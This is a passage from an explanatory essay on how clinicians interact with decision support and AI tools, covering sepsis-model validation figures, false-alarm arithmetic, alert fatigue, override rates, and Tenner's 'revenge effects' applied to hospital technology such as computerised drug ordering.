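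Selective prediction probably still improved the clinicians' decisions overall. For the 107 scores that everyone in both AI groups saw, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% in the group that saw every score and 83% in the group that had some scores hidden. Averaging these with the figures in the table, weighted by the number of scores, gives roughly 73%, 75% and 77% overall. A real system would do worse, because it would have to estimate which of its predictions are wrong.

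Overall accuracy also gives every error the same weight, but Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be more dangerous than overtreatment in acute respiratory failure. An unnecessary dose of antibiotics usually does less harm than leaving a severe pneumonia untreated.

### Reading a deferral as "no disease"

The clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the AI had found no sign of the disease. The researchers tried to prevent this by requiring each clinician in that group to pick the correct statement from a list of three before continuing. The correct statement was that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that she should make her own assessment. But a clinician who picked it could still fail to apply it several cases later.

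Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the visible scores made some diagnoses come to mind more easily. If the tool shows a high score for pneumonia and defers on heart failure, a doctor may feel that pneumonia explains the breathlessness, prescribe antibiotics and not consider a diuretic. Researchers could test this by hiding all three scores at once. If the visible scores are responsible, the extra undertreatment should disappear. Jabbour and colleagues cite a wildlife conservation experiment by Bondi and colleagues that showed participants either all of the AI's output or none of it. Deferral reduced the harm from inaccurate AI in that experiment, but the task and participants were very different, so this is only weak evidence.

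Clinicians might also reason that the AI would have recognised an obvious case, so a deferral makes the disease less likely. But when a system withholds its uncertain predictions, a deferral can make the disease more likely. Suppose 8 of 100 patients have COPD. The AI confidently identifies four of them, confidently clears 80 patients who do not have it and defers on the other 16. Four of those 16 have COPD, which is 25%, or about three times the rate among all the patients. In this example, a deferral should make the doctor more suspicious. The right interpretation depends on how the software decides which predictions to withhold, and the message on the screen did not explain that.

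The increase in untreated conditions occurred mostly among the 181 clinicians who said they had never used a decision support tool in practice. Their false-negative rate rose from 30% to 43%, while the rate among the 78 with experience rose only from 35% to 37%. The experienced clinicians were also older, more often male, and more often physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants, so experience with these tools may not explain the difference. The team did not test the difference for statistical significance.

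The message may not have caused the whole increase, because the cases without AI always came first. Clinicians who grew tired or hurried during the 20-minute survey might have prescribed fewer treatments in the later cases anyway. A group that worked through all nine cases without AI would have shown whether this happened.

### Distraction, omission and anchoring

Distraction occurs when a mark takes time or attention away from the rest of the film. In the study that AuntMinnie describes, the median reading time was 25 seconds for films without marks and 34 seconds for films with four or more. But films with many marks are probably harder to read in any case, and a longer reading need not mean a worse one. (Interruptive alerts distract in another way, covered in the next section.)

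Alberdi's readers who used the software did worse than those who didn't, by 13 points for cancers with misplaced marks and 25 points for cancers with no marks. This suggests that distraction was not the main problem, since misplaced marks would then have hurt readers more than no marks. The comparison may understate distraction, though, since a reader who recalled a woman because of a false mark was counted as correct even if the reader never saw the cancer.

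The evidence for omission is stronger. In both Alberdi's study and the one AuntMinnie describes, practising mammogram readers missed more real cancers when real software had failed to mark them. The size of the effect in routine screening is much less certain. Half of the women in Alberdi's study had cancer, whereas the Dutch screening programme found it in 0.72% of participants in 2024, according to Gommers's thesis. Readers may search differently when they expect to find cancer so much more often.

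Anchoring is easiest to show in numerical estimates. In Rosbach's study, the AI's figure had almost as much influence on the pathology experts' final estimates as their own first estimates did, although no group made a second estimate without AI. When the AI marks an image instead, anchoring is hard to distinguish from omission. A radiologist who calls an unmarked film normal may have stopped searching early, or she may have searched all of it with "normal" as her starting point and given too little weight to what she found. Eye tracking could help separate these explanations if researchers reported whether readers had looked directly at the cancers they missed.

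## Alerts, false alarms and information overload

A doctor who gets an interruptive alert while prescribing a painkiller has to read it, decide whether it applies to this patient, close it and remember what she was doing. A single alert takes little effort. A hospital can use a few figures about the software and the patients to estimate how many alerts she will get.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

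Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 patients for a condition that 20 of them (2%) have, using software with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The software flags 16 of the 20 and misses four. It also flags 98 of the 980 patients without the condition. Only 16 of its 114 alerts are true, a positive predictive value of 14%. If staff need five minutes to check each alert, they spend nine and a half hours, or about 36 minutes for each case detected.

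The same software's alerts would be correct much more often where the condition is common. If 10% of patients had it, 80 alerts would be true and 90 false, a positive predictive value of 47%. If only 0.5% had it, the value would be about 4%. A positive predictive value measured in an intensive care unit is therefore a poor guide to the value on a general ward.

Suppose the hospital adds models for four other conditions, each with the same 10% false-alarm rate. If the models err independently, about 41% of patients with none of the five conditions will get at least one false alarm (1 − 0.9⁵). Reducing that share to 10% would require a false-alarm rate of about 2% for each model. A committee that approves models one at a time could therefore overload the ward even if it finds each model acceptable.

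Real models' errors are correlated because a fast heart rate, for example, can raise several scores at once. So fewer patients trigger a false alarm, but each of them triggers more. The total is still one false alert for every two unaffected patients.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health records, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a new sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, about 12% of which involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%).

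Even a true alert is of little use if the doctor is already treating the patient. Only 183 of the flagged patients, about one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. An alert might have sped up treatment for these patients.

The burden is even heavier if staff respond to every high score. According to the website Patient Safety Solutions, if clinicians had re-evaluated a patient each time the score passed 6, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis within four hours.

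Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that these results were much worse than Epic's own. Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the research team accepted Epic's analysis on its own terms but objected to its use of billing codes to define sepsis, which they considered imprecise.

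Timing was also a problem in two emergency departments in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) reports that the median alert came just as the patient met the criteria for sepsis, so it gave staff no advance warning.

The number of alerts can rise even if nobody changes the software. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts around each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients the sepsis model flagged each day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The team did not measure accuracy, but the alerts may have been no less accurate than before,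 since hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and their remaining patients were sicker.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adapt to their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 health care organisations still ran the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four US health systems. For each health system, they set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

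The ranking score in the table is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the last column, every high score counts as an alert, and an alert counts as true only if sepsis followed within 12 hours.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Ranking score | Positive predictive value | Alerts per true alert |
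|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 21 |

Version 2 is clearly better than version 1, which had a positive predictive value of 7% to 14% on the same patients. But about three quarters or more of the patients flagged by version 2 never developed sepsis. MetroHealth had the best ranking score but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

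These results exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, because the model's scores are unreliable during that time if the patient has no blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the health system. At Michigan, where the share was highest, counting these patients as missed would lower the proportion of cases the model caught from 60% to about 42%.

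The hospitals were already using version 2 during this study, and the team identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics. An alert could therefore have been counted as correct because it prompted those orders (see the section on deployed models). Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. Across Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals, they tested a threshold that caught 82% of sepsis cases. About 11% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate an average of 8.7 flagged patients to find one case.

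Whether an alert is false also depends on how sepsis is defined. Among Dutta's 198,494 encounters, 5,832 met the definition researchers usually use, but only 2,366 met one based on the US government's hospital quality measure. A doctor could therefore correctly dismiss an alert under one definition even though the patient had sepsis under the other.

Dutta and colleagues also looked at only the model's scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis. The ranking score fell from 0.89 to 0.75, which suggests that the model separates patients less well before anyone is worried about them. The ranking score did not fall when they used the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics as the cut-off.

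### Counting patients or counting alerts

Whether a model's false-alarm rate looks tolerable can depend on whether researchers count patients or alerts. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on 31,951 encounters at three hospitals near Boston, using a version 2 model not adapted to local patients. Counted by patient, there were six false alerts for every true one. When the team instead checked each hour whether a recent high score preceded sepsis within eight hours, there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

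Neither figure quite matches what a nurse would experience. The per-patient count leaves out repeated alerts, and the hourly count classes a warning ten hours before sepsis as false, even though the nurse might have welcomed it.

Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for several hours after one fires. A 2026 study by Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, which greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make them accurate. In a simulation by Tuttle and colleagues, muting lowered the average ranking score from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. Many patients who later developed sepsis had triggered a premature alert, and the mute then suppressed the alert that would have come in time.

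### Why clinicians stop responding

Alert fatigue, in which clinicians respond less to alerts after seeing many irrelevant or false ones, has at least two possible causes. Clinicians may receive more alerts than they can sort through, or an alert may lose its effect as they get used to it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, they received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, and the clinicians overall accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

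A clinician's acceptance rate for reminders was about 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats, meaning reminders the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug warnings were repeats. Acceptance showed no relation to the number of patients or visits a clinician had.

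If the additional reminders cause the lower acceptance, adding more soon reduces the number that clinicians act on. A clinician who sees three reminders per visit and accepts 25% acts on an average of 0.75 per visit. A fourth reminder would lower her acceptance rate to 17.5%, and she would act on 0.70.

But ignoring reminders may be a cause of more reminders and repeats rather than a result, because a reminder that a clinician ignores is likely to return at the patient's next visit. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder overrode its later repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it. Ancker and colleagues observed existing differences between clinicians and did not add or remove alerts, so their data cannot establish which causes the other.

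Ancker and colleagues found little sign that doctors respond less to alerts as the alerts become familiar. Responses to only one of six new reminders peaked early and then declined. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and the decline may have occurred because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are too few to rule the effect out. In a study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

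Bad timing can also make clinicians dismiss an alert that is correct. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) quotes a clinician on an alert about resuscitation status that appears when they open a patient's record: "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal". The same clinician wanted an additional alert for when all of a patient's blood tests were back.

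The problem is more dangerous with wearable monitors, since their alarms may signal that a patient is getting worse. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerting and positive effects in 14. In some of the studies, staff ignored alarms or deliberately disabled them.

### When an override is correct

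Override rates vary so much between kinds of alert that an average would not be very informative. Ancker and colleagues cite a range of 49% to 96%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports a rate above 90% for some medication alerts. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), clinicians overrode 60% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reports a rate of 37% for 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers.

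A high rate does not in itself show that patients come to harm. Take the 114 alerts from the example at the start of this section, and imagine two clinicians who each override 98 of them. One recognises every false alert, while the other overrides alerts at random:

| | True alerts acted on | True alerts overridden | False alerts acted on | False alerts overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
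| Recognises false alerts | 16 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 86% |
| Overrides at random | 2 | 14 | 14 | 84 | 86% |

The clinician who overrides alerts at random misses 14 patients with the condition, and this would not be detectable from the override rate. A clinician who never overrode an alert would have an override rate of zero but would act on all 98 false alarms.

An override is correct if the alert is wrong about the patient, for example if it warns of an allergy to a drug he has taken before without a reaction. It can also be correct if the alert is right but following it would do more harm than good. For example, a patient with a dangerous infection may need an antibiotic that interacts with his other medicine, and the doctor can lower the dose of that medicine and monitor him.

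The painkiller alerts show that overriding can be selective. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, but only 4% of those for patients who had not. They also overrode fewer alerts for patients with the slowest breakdown of the drug (30%) than for those with moderately slow breakdown (39%). Some overrides for previous users may have been habit, since a doctor renewing an old prescription may not reconsider it, and previous use does not prove that a drug is safe. Still, dismissing every alert would not produce these differences. The yearly override rate also stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, with no sign that clinicians were becoming less responsive to these alerts.

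Sometimes the alert itself is faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that prompts hospital doctors to verify a new patient's home medicines. It fires if the doctor opens the list before the pharmacist has finished with it. Another version fires by accident when an outpatient doctor opens the record, and neither doctor can do anything useful with the alert.

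An accurate alert that reaches the right person can also waste their time. Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann (2026), in *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support*, give the example of software that detects a misplaced breathing tube on a chest X-ray. Intensive care staff already do this quickly and well, so the alert creates what Vinnakota et al. call "false-work", checking that brings no clinical gain. They argue this but have no measurements to support it.

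Finally, a recorded override does not necessarily mean that the clinician ignored the alert. In Ancker's study, a reminder counted as accepted only if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the suggested set of orders, so a doctor who closed a vaccination reminder and then ordered the vaccine in her usual way was counted as overriding it. In the blood pressure study, clinicians gave one of three reasons for 88% of overrides: they would repeat the measurement, review the record or talk to the patient. These are sensible responses to one high reading, but choosing a reason from a list does not prove that the clinician followed through.

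### Text that someone has to check

A doctor can close an alert with one click, but she has to read a long LLM answer before she knows whether it is any use. Drafted replies to patients have the same cost. Suppose she can write a reply in *w* minutes, needs *c* minutes to read, check and correct a draft, and can use a share *u* of the drafts. She discards the others and writes the reply herself. Drafts save her time only if:

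*c* < *u* × *w*

If a clinician takes three minutes to write a reply and can use 40% of the AI drafts, she breaks even at 72 seconds of checking per draft. On a hypothetical day with 50 messages, writing every reply herself takes 150 minutes. If she checks each draft for a minute and writes the 30 replies whose drafts she can't use, she needs 140 minutes. Checking each draft for only 20 seconds reduces the total to about 107 minutes, so most of the time she could save comes from checking less.

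Summaries of medical records are harder to check than drafts. A doctor can check a penicillin allergy listed in an AI summary against the record, but if the summary leaves the allergy out, nothing on the screen prompts her to look. To be sure that nothing is missing, she would have to read the whole record, which the summary was supposed to save her from doing.

Researchers have rarely measured how long this checking takes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published up to October 2025 and found only 11 on administration and documentation. In all 11, a person had to review and sign off the AI's output, such as a draft note or a billing code. Only three reported an objective measure of efficiency (documentation time, coding time and reaction time). One other study asked clinicians whether they thought they had saved time.

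Nine of the 11 studies reported positive results, but many of the measures concerned whether staff found the tool useful and acceptable. A drop in documentation time would also be hard to interpret, because staff could be typing less or reading less carefully. In one study, specialists who check billing codes treated the AI's output as a "rough draft", corrected it repeatedly and kept full responsibility for the result.

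Evidence from related tasks gives little reason to assume that AI text saves time. In the management trial by Goh's group described earlier, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions but took about two minutes longer per case. *Workload and workflow implications* (2023), a review of decision support in general practice, found ten articles that mentioned alert fatigue, none of which reported shorter consultations.

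### Ignoring and accepting under the same pressure

A clinician who has no time to check an output can either ignore it or accept it, and a sensible one chooses according to how often such outputs are right. In the example of the 1,000 patients, 86% of alerts are false, so ignoring an alert unread is usually correct. If 95% of drafted replies are correct, sending one unread is usually correct too. Both habits fail in a minority of cases, but these include every flagged patient who has the condition and every patient who receives a wrong reply.

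Overload can make a clinician dismiss alerts and accept drafted replies uncritically within the same shift, partly because both save effort. Closing an alert takes a second, but if she rejects a draft, she has to write the reply herself.

A nurse who has learned that most sepsis alerts are false may ignore them, but still feel reassured when the same program does not flag a patient. At the threshold used in the four-system study, version 2 of Epic's model misses 40% of sepsis cases.

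An acceptance rate alone cannot distinguish these habits from good judgement. Researchers would have to record whether each output was right and see how responses change as the load rises:

| What happens under a heavier load | Clinician follows right outputs | Clinician follows wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate dismissal | Less often | Less often |
| Uncritical acceptance | More often | More often |
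| Loss of judgement | Less often | More often |
| Better sorting | As often or more often | Less often |

Ancker's study fits either the first or the last row, because the team could not manually review more than a million alerts to see which were appropriate. However, they cite a smaller study in which experts reviewed overridden warnings about drug interactions. In that study, the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time, which points to dismissal of true alerts.

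The closest evidence for uncritical acceptance is the pathology experiment by Rosbach's team, in which time pressure made experts give the AI's estimates more weight. But it did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, so the experiment is clearer evidence of greater reliance on the AI than of uncritical acceptance.

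## Revenge effects in complex systems

Hospitals install sepsis alerts so that fewer patients with sepsis go untreated. If staff get so used to false alerts that they dismiss true ones, more patients could go untreated than before. Edward Tenner, a historian of technology, named such reversals "revenge effects" in his 1996 book *Why Things Bite Back*.

In *Why Things Bite Back*, an interview in Invention & Technology, Tenner says that he began with antilock brakes. Many early buyers were risk-taking drivers who used the brakes to drive faster, and so may have had more accidents. He also noticed that office computers, which people had expected to replace paper, led them to print more of it. Both technologies worked, but the way people used them caused problems.

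Tenner distinguishes revenge effects from side effects and trade-offs. His example of a side effect, according to London Review of Books' *Why Things Bite Back*, is a drug that cures leukaemia but makes the patient's hair fall out. Farnam Street's *When Technology Takes Revenge* quotes his example of a trade-off, safety features that raise air fares. A revenge effect would occur if a new rule required parents to buy a separate seat for each infant, many families drove instead, and more children died in accidents than if they had flown on their parents' laps.

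The licence fee for sepsis software is part of a trade-off, and a rash from an unnecessary antibiotic is a side effect. Cases of untreated sepsis after doctors dismiss true alerts could add up to a revenge effect.

Accounts of revenge effects differ in how much harm they require. Farnam Street's definition requires the benefit to reverse for "at least a small subset of users". By that standard, nearly every decision aid has revenge effects. The students in Skitka's study missed events that their aid failed to announce, although they did better overall with the aid than without it. Tenner's examples set a stricter standard. In his airline example, the total number of deaths would have to rise. In his burglar alarm example, described in a review by CAP, a policy research centre in Munich, the alarms protected their owners but may have promoted crime elsewhere. The stricter standard is more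 useful to a hospital, which needs to know whether its patients as a whole are better off.

### Tenner's five forms

Tenner sorts revenge effects into five forms. Balaji Bikshandi, an intensive care physician, applied them to medicine in MJA InSight+. The last three illustrations below are his.

| Form | What happens | Clinical illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranging | The problem moves to other people or another place | Hypothetical: triage software moves suspected bleeds up the list, and a patient whose bleed it missed waits longer than he would have in order of arrival |
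| Repeating | A task becomes easier, so people do it more often and save no time | Hypothetical: a doctor answers messages faster with drafted replies, her patients write more often, and she spends as long on messages as before |
| Recomplicating | Added features make a simple tool harder to use safely | Documented: patients could give themselves pain relief by pressing a button, but an added continuous infusion, which they did not control, led to accidental overdoses |
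| Regenerating | The solution revives or strengthens the problem | Documented: antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply |
| Recongesting | A fast system slows down as more people use it | Hypothetical: electronic records become slower as staff enter and look up more information |

The forms can overlap. If doctors write longer notes because typing is easy, and those notes slow everyone down, the effect is both repeating and recongesting.

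Tenner also describes a shift from sudden problems to lasting ones. According to the London Review of Books, faster evacuation and a federal programme in the late 1970s greatly reduced the number of Americans who died of head injuries before reaching hospital. Many more people then lived with severe brain damage and needed daily care. Few would call this a revenge effect by the stricter standard, since most of these patients would otherwise have died.

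### How one change spreads through a hospital

In a sociotechnical system such as a hospital, people and equipment depend on each other so closely that a change to either affects both. Tenner thinks revenge effects are most likely where the parts of a system are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one spreads quickly to others. *The Gremlin in the Machine*, by Lears, repeats Tenner's comparison of a crowded beach with a stadium. Lifeguards can clear the beach when a storm approaches, but in a full stadium, where gates and turnstiles confine the crowd, one person's fall can start a crush.

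Giving a drug is tightly coupled work, in which each step relies on the one before. A doctor orders the drug, a pharmacist checks and dispenses it, and a nurse gives it to the patient. Suppose a doctor writes an order for penicillin at the bedside and hands the chart to a nurse, who remembers that the patient had a rash last time and says so. If the doctor orders by computer from another floor, the nurse may first hear of the penicillin when it arrives on the ward. The hospital meant only to replace handwritten orders, but it also removed an informal check that no procedure required.

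*Rethinking the electronic health record through the quadruple aim* reports from ten technology projects in Quebec that some staff had fewer informal "corridor" discussions with colleagues. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) reviews 22 long-term studies of machine learning in care and finds similar disruptions. In one study, a tool made face-to-face contact during sepsis diagnosis unnecessary. In another, software compiled patients' medical histories, but clinicians rarely received them because overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver them.

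Staff also adapt in ways designers did not plan. *Exploring Workarounds Related to Electronic Health Record System Usage* mentions clinicians who deliberately order the wrong drug so that an alert will suggest the right one. The paper lists this among the desirable surprises, but the practice is safe only if the alert appears.

A useful tool can become a source of pressure when goals conflict. Prineas (2026), in *The Nemesis Effect in Healthcare*, gives the example of an AI scribe, software that writes up a consultation. The doctor has more time to listen to the patient but still has to check the text. The clinic may not count the time spent checking and may book more patients.

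Suppose a doctor sees 16 patients a day, spending 15 minutes with each and five minutes on each note, for a total of 320 minutes. With the scribe, she needs three minutes to check each note, which saves her 32 minutes a day. The clinic assumes she has saved all 80 minutes of note-writing and adds five patients. Seeing 21 patients takes 315 minutes, so to finish on time she has to check 21 notes in five minutes, or about 14 seconds each. Prineas offers the scribe as an anecdote and says hard data on such effects in patient safety are lacking.

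### Computerised ordering of drugs and tests

Hospitals faced many of these problems when doctors began ordering drugs and tests by computer instead of on paper. The new systems eliminated illegible handwriting, and studies had reported up to 81% fewer medication errors.

*Some Unintended Consequences of Information Technology in Health Care* (Ash, Berg and Coiera, 2004) describes errors that clinical information systems can create. Some occur when people enter or look up information, for example when a doctor selects the wrong patient from a list. Others are failures of communication and coordination, for example when a doctor assumes that a nurse knows about an urgent order because it is in the computer.

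A year later, Koppel, Metlay and colleagues examined one system in detail in *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* (2005). According to Broder, in *Study*, they held five focus groups and 32 interviews at a 705-bed teaching hospital and surveyed 261 staff. They identified 22 situations in which the system made medication errors more likely. AHRQ PSNet's *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* (2011) attributes some of these to fragmented information. Doctors also mistook the doses the pharmacy stocked for recommended doses. If the screen showed only 10 mg tablets of a drug usually taken in 20 mg doses, a doctor might order too little.

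Critics told American Medical News (2005) that the system dated from the late 1960s and that the hospital no longer used it. Carolyn Clancy, director of AHRQ, which had funded the study, pointed out in its *Patient Safety/Quality* that the study covered one hospital and one product. Other systems may therefore not have the same 22 faults, but newer software can also fragment information or display it misleadingly.

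A more basic limitation is that Koppel's team looked for ways the system could cause errors but did not test whether total errors had risen. If doctors make 100 errors a month with paper orders, a computer that prevents 74 of them and causes 20 new ones leaves 46. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, a meta-analysis, found a similar average reduction. Hospitals had 0.46 times as many medication errors with computerised ordering as with paper (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.60) and 0.47 times as many preventable drug injuries (0.31 to 0.71). Koppel's findings are therefore compatible with a large net benefit. However, 13 of the 16 studies compared hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed, and the meta-analysis excluded studies of children.

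Like Koppel's study, counts of error reports do not show how many errors a technology prevented. *Perceptual Gaps Between Clinicians and Technologists on Health Information Technology-Related Errors*, for example, cites 889 medication error reports from Pennsylvania in the first half of 2016 that listed information technology as a contributing factor.

### Child deaths in Pittsburgh

Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) expected computerised ordering to reduce deaths at the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. Their paper, *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, compares children transferred from other hospitals in the 13 months before the change with those transferred in the five months after it. Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005) reports that mortality rose from 2.8% to 6.57%, or about 38 more deaths per 1,000 children. In *Computerized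 order system linked with increased pediatric mortality*, Carr and First (2014) report a more than threefold increase in risk after adjusting for differences between the patients.

Han and colleagues gave plausible explanations. Doctors could previously order drugs while a critically ill child was still on the way, but the new system accepted orders only after the child had arrived and been registered. Doctors also spent more time entering orders and less time with patients, and the hospital had moved medicines from the bedside to the central pharmacy.

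Later studies did not find the same rise. Del Beccaro and colleagues (2006) found no increase in deaths in a children's intensive care unit in Seattle. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system* found no significant change among critically ill patients older than 12. It also cites a study by Longhurst and colleagues in which mortality at another children's hospital fell by 20% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 40%). *Intervention Component Analysis (ICA)* reviewed 20 studies of electronic prescribing for children. Of the 15 that measured medication errors, nine found a significant reduction and none found a significant increase. Only one of the 20 found a significant rise in mortality.

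One explanation for the difference is that Pittsburgh introduced its system badly. The hospital installed it in six days and changed both where it kept its medicines and how doctors ordered them. AHRQ PSNet's *Lessons from "unexpected increased mortality after implementation"* (2011) describes a commentary in which Sittig and colleagues drew lessons from the case that could help hospitals introducing such systems later avoid the same mistakes.

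The rise in Pittsburgh could also have had other causes. The second period lasted only five months, compared with thirteen for the first, so it did not cover every season and a bad winter may have raised its figure. The hospital also had no comparison group that kept paper orders over the same months. The 20% fall calls for the same caution, because it also comes from a before-and-after comparison and its confidence interval almost reaches zero.

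The delays are specific enough that the new arrangements probably harmed some children in Pittsburgh, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. The software's effect also can't be separated from the effects of the other changes. A hospital that buys an AI product therefore can't assume it will get the results another hospital had with the same product.

### The nemesis effect and the experience of users

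Prineas, an anaesthetist in Australia, calls it a "nemesis effect" when a clinical intervention makes the outcome it was meant to prevent more likely. He also includes other perverse effects that cancel the intervention's benefits, so his category is broader than Tenner's.

Prineas describes a case from tonsil surgery in Britain. In 2001, the government ordered hospitals to replace reusable instruments with disposable ones, because reusable instruments might in theory transmit variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease. The disposable instruments worked less well, and Prineas reports that they caused more deaths and complications than the theoretical risk they were meant to remove. The government reversed the order. The case is strong because officials could compare the disposable instruments with an alternative that surgeons already knew how to use.

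His case of European limits on working hours is weaker. The limits reduced fatigue among hospital doctors, but they also led to more handovers between shifts and less time for training. According to Prineas, whether safety improved overall is still controversial. An uncertain benefit is not a reversal. (He also discusses the loss of clinical skills, which the next section covers.)

Patients experience some unintended effects that hospital staff may not see. *What are the unintended patient safety consequences of healthcare technologies?* (Abdelaziz, Garfield and colleagues, 2024) reports on five online focus groups with 29 patients and members of the public and 11 health professionals in the UK. They discussed technologies ranging from fitness trackers to decision support. The researchers grouped the problems into five themes: unequal access, extra work for users, loss of human contact, over-reliance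 on technology and unclear responsibilities.

Some of these problems resemble revenge effects. Patients may enter a worrying reading in an app and believe that a clinician will see it, when nobody is checking. They might then wait for a reply when they would otherwise have phoned the clinic. One participant described a woman who kept worrying that a device meant to simplify her life wasn't working, which she called "an infernal loop". Other problems, such as poor broadband, prevent some patients from benefiting but don't cause the technology to backfire.

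Abdelaziz and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have blamed technology for wider problems, such as a lack of resources. Focus groups with 40 people in total also can't show how common an effect is, but they can suggest what to measure, including things hospital records miss, such as phone calls that patients did not make.

### Prediction or hindsight

Critics have doubted that Tenner's concept explains much. A reviewer in the London Review of Books points out that he has no general mechanism for revenge effects. Evolution explains why pests become resistant to pesticides, but a telephone system gains nothing by failing. The reviewer also argues that whether something is a revenge effect or a side effect depends on how one describes the original intention. In the case of the tonsil instruments, the deaths from surgery were a side effect if the aim was to prevent brain disease, but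 a revenge effect if it was to make tonsil surgery safer.

In Invention & Technology's *When Readers Bite Back* (1997), the sociologist Eugene Rosa objected that Tenner concentrates on bad surprises, although people are just as poor at predicting good ones. Tenner acknowledged this emphasis and attributed it partly to the book's length. Rosa's objection matters when estimating risk, because a collection of technologies that backfired cannot show how often technologies backfire.

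Revenge effects are easy to find in hindsight. If a hospital tracks 20 independent outcomes after installing a tool, and each has a 5% chance of looking significantly worse by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.95²⁰). With five forms of revenge effect to choose from, someone can probably fit the result to one of them.

Prineas's technical definition is especially hard to test. It holds that any intervention planned within a narrow frame of reference "will tend toward some degradation" of the wider system through unseen effects. If researchers find no harm, a defender can always say that the harm is still unseen.

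If Tenner is right about tight coupling, problems should appear more often in tasks closely linked to the one a tool replaces than in tasks with little connection to it. Researchers could test this. In Pittsburgh, it would have been a reason to examine how drugs reached a newly arrived child, but not a way to predict whether deaths would rise or by how much.

More specific theories make better predictions. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) listed hazards of clinical AI before most hospitals used it. One was that a busy clinician would stop considering alternatives when a usually reliable system agreed with her diagnosis. A hospital can test this by comparing how often clinicians order further tests with and without the system's agreement. Such lists also count against Tenner's remark that "the real perils are not those we feared", since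 Bainbridge had described several perils of automation more than a decade before Tenner's book.

### A test for revenge effects

Someone who claims that a tool has had a revenge effect should be able to show that:

- the harm that increased is the one the tool was meant to reduce, as the hospital described it before installing the tool;
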